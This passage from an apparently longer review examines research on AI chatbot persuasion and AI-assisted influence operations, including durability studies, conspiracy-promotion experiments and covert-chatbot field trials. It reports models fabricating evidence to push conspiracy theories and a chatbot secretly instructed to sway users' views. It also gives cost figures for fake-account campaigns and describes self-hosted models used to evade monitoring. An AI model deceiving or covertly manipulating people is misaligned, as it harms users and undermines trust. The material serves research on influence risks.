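Claude did best and Grok worst overall, as in the August experiment. But GPT-5 had the highest figure in the table with one prompt and nearly the lowest with the other, so the ranking depends on the prompt. The margins of error for each prompt are also wide, about 5 to 11 points either way.

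The drop for GPT-5 complicates the explanation based on facts. The drop is probably more than chance, because an earlier model, GPT-4.1, had also become less persuasive when the researchers told it to use facts. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not shift opinions further either. Opinions shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as call their state representative. Chen and colleagues warn against reading these patterns as causes, acknowledging that a chatbot may suggest action once someone already agrees. The slowed-down AI remains the stronger evidence, but asking a model for facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

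### How long the effects last

Musser wrote in 2021 that it was uncertain how long the effects would last, and researchers have since followed up with participants in several of the conversation experiments. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the *Levers* study, and about a third of the effect remained in the American election experiment.

The contest with expert persuaders had the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers again surveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's immediate effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and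 neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Most of the change fades, so a campaign relying on one conversation would do best to hold it shortly before a vote. The small change that remains after ten months eases another doubt about the 2021 survey, that respondents might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because people have little reason to keep doing that for so long. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations on the same subject over several months would sustain the effect.

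### Whether falsehoods persuade as well as facts

The messages in CSET's experiment were mostly opinion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people of falsehoods, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either that it was true or that it was false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

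The researchers first used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. For both models, chance could explain the difference between the size of the increase and the size of the decrease. The safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to.

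One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which the chatbot explained what was false. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the corrections came immediately, from a chatbot that rebutted each false claim, and the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them. Targets of a covert influence operation would rarely get that kind of help.

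In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points, but lowered belief about as much as before. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to, often because it started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for a theory, its effect was still about two-thirds as large as before, apparently because it selected true facts and left out the context.

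This seems at odds with the *Levers* result, in which made-up information gave a model no advantage. The likely explanation is that most policy questions have good true arguments on both sides, so a persuader loses little by being accurate. Someone promoting a false conspiracy theory has much less true material to work with.

The fourth experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, and Claude was at least as persuasive as the other two.

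Costello and colleagues also asked these participants to draft a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. This is closer to what an influence operation needs, because its targets can help spread the message. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. After one promoting it, the proportion rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok, which was just within the range chance could explain, and Gemini produced no clear increase. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody in the experiment posted anything.

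### Distrust of the chatbot

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave some participants a reason to suspect the chatbot of taking sides against them, which most of these experiments had not done. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

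Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With this warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that they resisted the chatbot's arguments instead of ignoring them. The information they resisted was accurate, since ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and was defending the consensus among economists. A politician could use such a warning against a chatbot that corrects false claims.

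### What the experiments share with the 2021 test

Most of these studies recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays members to take part in research. Participants therefore started a conversation about politics because they were paid to, much as respondents in 2021 read GPT-3's messages because they were part of a survey. In the *Levers* study, though, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic payment, and they continued for seven on average. Even so, people who sign up for studies may be unusually willing to hear an argument out, and nothing else on the page competed for their attention.

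Participants also heard from only one side, so none of these experiments measured how people respond to two chatbots arguing for rival positions on the same issue. In an election, opposing campaigns could each use a persuasive chatbot, and someone who talked to both might end up with roughly the views they started with.

Apart from the donations, the experiments measured only stated opinions and intentions. A person who rates a candidate 3 points higher may still vote for the opponent, and an undecided person who becomes more favorable to a policy may never act on that opinion.

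## Whether the effects appear outside experiments

Before a political message can change public opinion, someone must write it, it must reach people, and they must pay attention to it. It must then change their minds, and the change must survive the opposing arguments they hear later. Survey experiments like CSET's measure only whether the message changes minds. Outside a survey, even a very persuasive message will do little if most people never see it or scroll past it.

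### An eight-week field experiment

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly, but a company could try to influence their political views more subtly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work.

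Researchers built their own chatbot app, similar to ChatGPT, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. After participants had used the app for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used an ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

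Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also estimated how each would have changed the vote if a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure. The covert arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 0.034 effect was barely statistically significant under the preregistered test, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

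One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention basic income to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks only a third had encountered it. They then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject, which came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. A chatbot would have even fewer chances to raise most political issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the app, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

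The arguments also had little effect on the people who did receive them. Adjusting for people who received none raises the estimate to 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. But in a separate test where people talked directly about basic income, the same two models moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people much less than a discussion of the subject.

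The timing of the measurements favors the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 after adjusting for those who received no argument. These people were not a random group, so the figures are only suggestive, but fading probably explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers canceled a planned follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

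Participants in the covert group rated the app as slightly more biased than the others did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they used it about as much during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both effectively and secretly, because raising politics more often or arguing harder would make the effort easier to spot. Outside auditors could also send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and watch for answers that become more political.

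That conclusion is convincing for a restrained instruction on a single issue. A company could go further and train a model to be persuasive, which the researchers did not do. Participants had also agreed to take part knowing they might see persuasive material. But the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

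The experiment also does not show what would happen in the situation that concerned CSET, a social media feed full of short messages from accounts that seem to belong to different people. Someone who sees fifty apparent strangers make the same argument may take it as a sign of what the public thinks, and a single chatbot cannot create that impression.

### The cost of persuading one voter

A campaign deciding whether to use chatbots has to consider the cost of getting people to talk to one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) combines this cost with the effect of the conversation, using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. The cost per person persuaded is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that the message changes that person's mind.

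In experiments with 10,417 participants in total, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of people arguing for the same policies. In the experiment on college tuition for immigrants, chatbots and videos both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. The researchers used the 5-point figure as their estimate of the lasting effect.

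For video ads, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if people saw the video as a YouTube ad they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which means an ad persuades one viewer in 2,000. For chatbots, they assumed the whole effect would remain, so one conversation in 20 persuades someone. They then recruited people through ads on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward, and calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific.

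| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad without reward | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbots' advantage depends on these unequal assumptions, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the YouTube ad kept 14% of its effect, as the median expert expected, it would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbots lost half of their effect, they would cost $96 to $148. So the estimates don't show that chatbots are cheaper than ads.

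Judging by the recruitment figures, a campaign could run out of people willing to talk to a chatbot long before it ran out of money. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering a reward, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or fewer than 1 in 100. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the US, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade an estimated 5,500.

### The cost of posts and fake accounts

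An influence operation can avoid this problem by posting on platforms people already use. At Black Hat in 2021, Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of producing 1% of all Twitter posts with GPT-3. Twitter carried about 850 million posts a day, so the operation would need 8.5 million a day. GPT-3 took about 1.5 seconds per post, so about 150 copies of the model would have to run around the clock. At about $50 an hour for each copy's hardware, this would cost $65 million a year, or roughly 2 cents per post. The operation would also need about 350,000 accounts if each posted once an hour.

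These numbers help explain the CSET team's advice on countermeasures. In its slides, the team saw "very little hope" of identifying automated accounts by their writing, and recommended looking for accounts and networks that post too much. A campaign needs accounts to post from even if it keeps rewriting its text, and CSET's summary likewise advised targeting a campaign's infrastructure, such as its fake accounts, instead of trying to determine who or what wrote the text.

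Computing soon became much cheaper. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put the cost of a short post from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, at about a quarter of a cent. At that price, the same 1% of Twitter would cost about $7 million a year. With GPT-3.5, which was 30 times cheaper, it would cost about $250,000.

By then, the main expense was paying people to check the posts. Using reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms, Musser estimated that a human-written post cost about 44 cents on average. Having a model draft posts for a person to review saves money if reviewing enough drafts to find a usable one takes less time than writing a post. If an editor can review four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, more than one draft in four has to be usable. Musser's average break-even point was also about 25%. A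 model with three usable drafts in four would cut costs by about two-thirds, saving around $3 million over 10 million posts. If only one in fifty were usable, writing the posts by hand would be cheaper.

Fake accounts are also cheap to open. In *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025), researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the prices that vendors charge for the text-message verification a new account needs. Verification for X, formerly Twitter, cost about 10 cents on average. At that price, verifying 350,000 accounts would cost $35,000. Keeping the accounts running is harder because platforms close accounts they suspect. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing its posts. Some verifications also fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service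 worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

Governments can make accounts more expensive. Verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, compared with $0.26 in the US. But an operation can register a Facebook account in a country where verification is cheap and use it to post about another country's election. National rules make more difference on WhatsApp and Telegram, where users can see which country a phone number comes from. In the month before a national election, the price of verification in that country rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The Cambridge team attributes the increases to demand from influence operations, though it could not identify the buyers.

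### AI in known influence operations

The best evidence of what AI adds to a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, its operators mostly copied articles from partisan sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. They then started using AI to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. They didn't always check the results. One published article included a note that it came from GPT-3, and another included a note that it portrayed Democrats and Joe Biden "in a negative light", as instructed.

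After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible whichever set they read. So the operators produced much more material without making it noticeably less persuasive, which is what CSET had predicted a human-machine team could do. The researchers can't rule out that something else, such as the site's staffing, changed at the same time.

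The researchers did not measure how many people read the AI-written articles. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. But the researchers describe the site's false stories as carefully crafted, and think the AI-rewritten news mainly served to make the site look genuine. The yacht story's reach is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive AI text is.

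Later operations used the same approach on a larger scale. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes CopyCop, a Russian network with more than 300 fake news sites. Its operators run modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own computers, so no AI company can monitor their use or close their accounts. Musser anticipated this problem in 2023, when he calculated that if a freely downloadable model worked 90% as well as a commercial one, even ideal monitoring of the commercial model would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign.

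OpenAI's reports on the accounts it bans show a wider range of uses. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming AI data centers for higher electricity prices. In August, OpenAI reported on Russia-linked accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The campaign also publicized a fake index of countries' "sovereignty" (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*). Despite the campaign's access to ChatGPT, a Telegram channel involved in it used garbled wording, promising readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

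The most successful operation OpenAI has reported used little AI for its public content. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a fake research center in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the group also used it to create fake leaked documents. But much of the center's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

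OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The categories reflect how far a campaign spreads, not how many people it persuades. The operators said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they were reporting to a boss and had reason to exaggerate. An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles with fake bylines in publications. That is firmer evidence of distribution, though it does not show whether any readers changed their minds.

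### Two explanations for the thin evidence of impact

There are two possible explanations for the lack of evidence that such campaigns change opinions. One is that the campaigns mostly don't change them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is much easier than getting people's attention and shifting views they already hold. The covert chatbot experiment and the response to the Meta ads support his point about attention. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

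The other explanation is that the effects exist but are too small or too well hidden to detect. A 1-point shift could decide a close election, but the covert chatbot's 1-point shift had a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 18,000 people, seven times as many, in an experiment where the researchers controlled who saw what. A real operation has no control group, and its targets also see news, ads and other people's posts.

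Researchers still disagree about the impact of Russia's 2016 operation, the best-documented campaign. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that, at its height, the operation published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. The lack of proven effects from AI-assisted campaigns is therefore weak evidence that they had none, but it counts against very large ones. A campaign that moved votes by anything like the 21 points seen after an open conversation would be hard to miss in polls and election results.

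The known operations are also not a representative sample. DC Weekly's operators published their model's notes by mistake, and OpenAI can ban only people who use its products. A more careful group running its own model might never appear in these reports, and it could have done better or worse than the groups that do.
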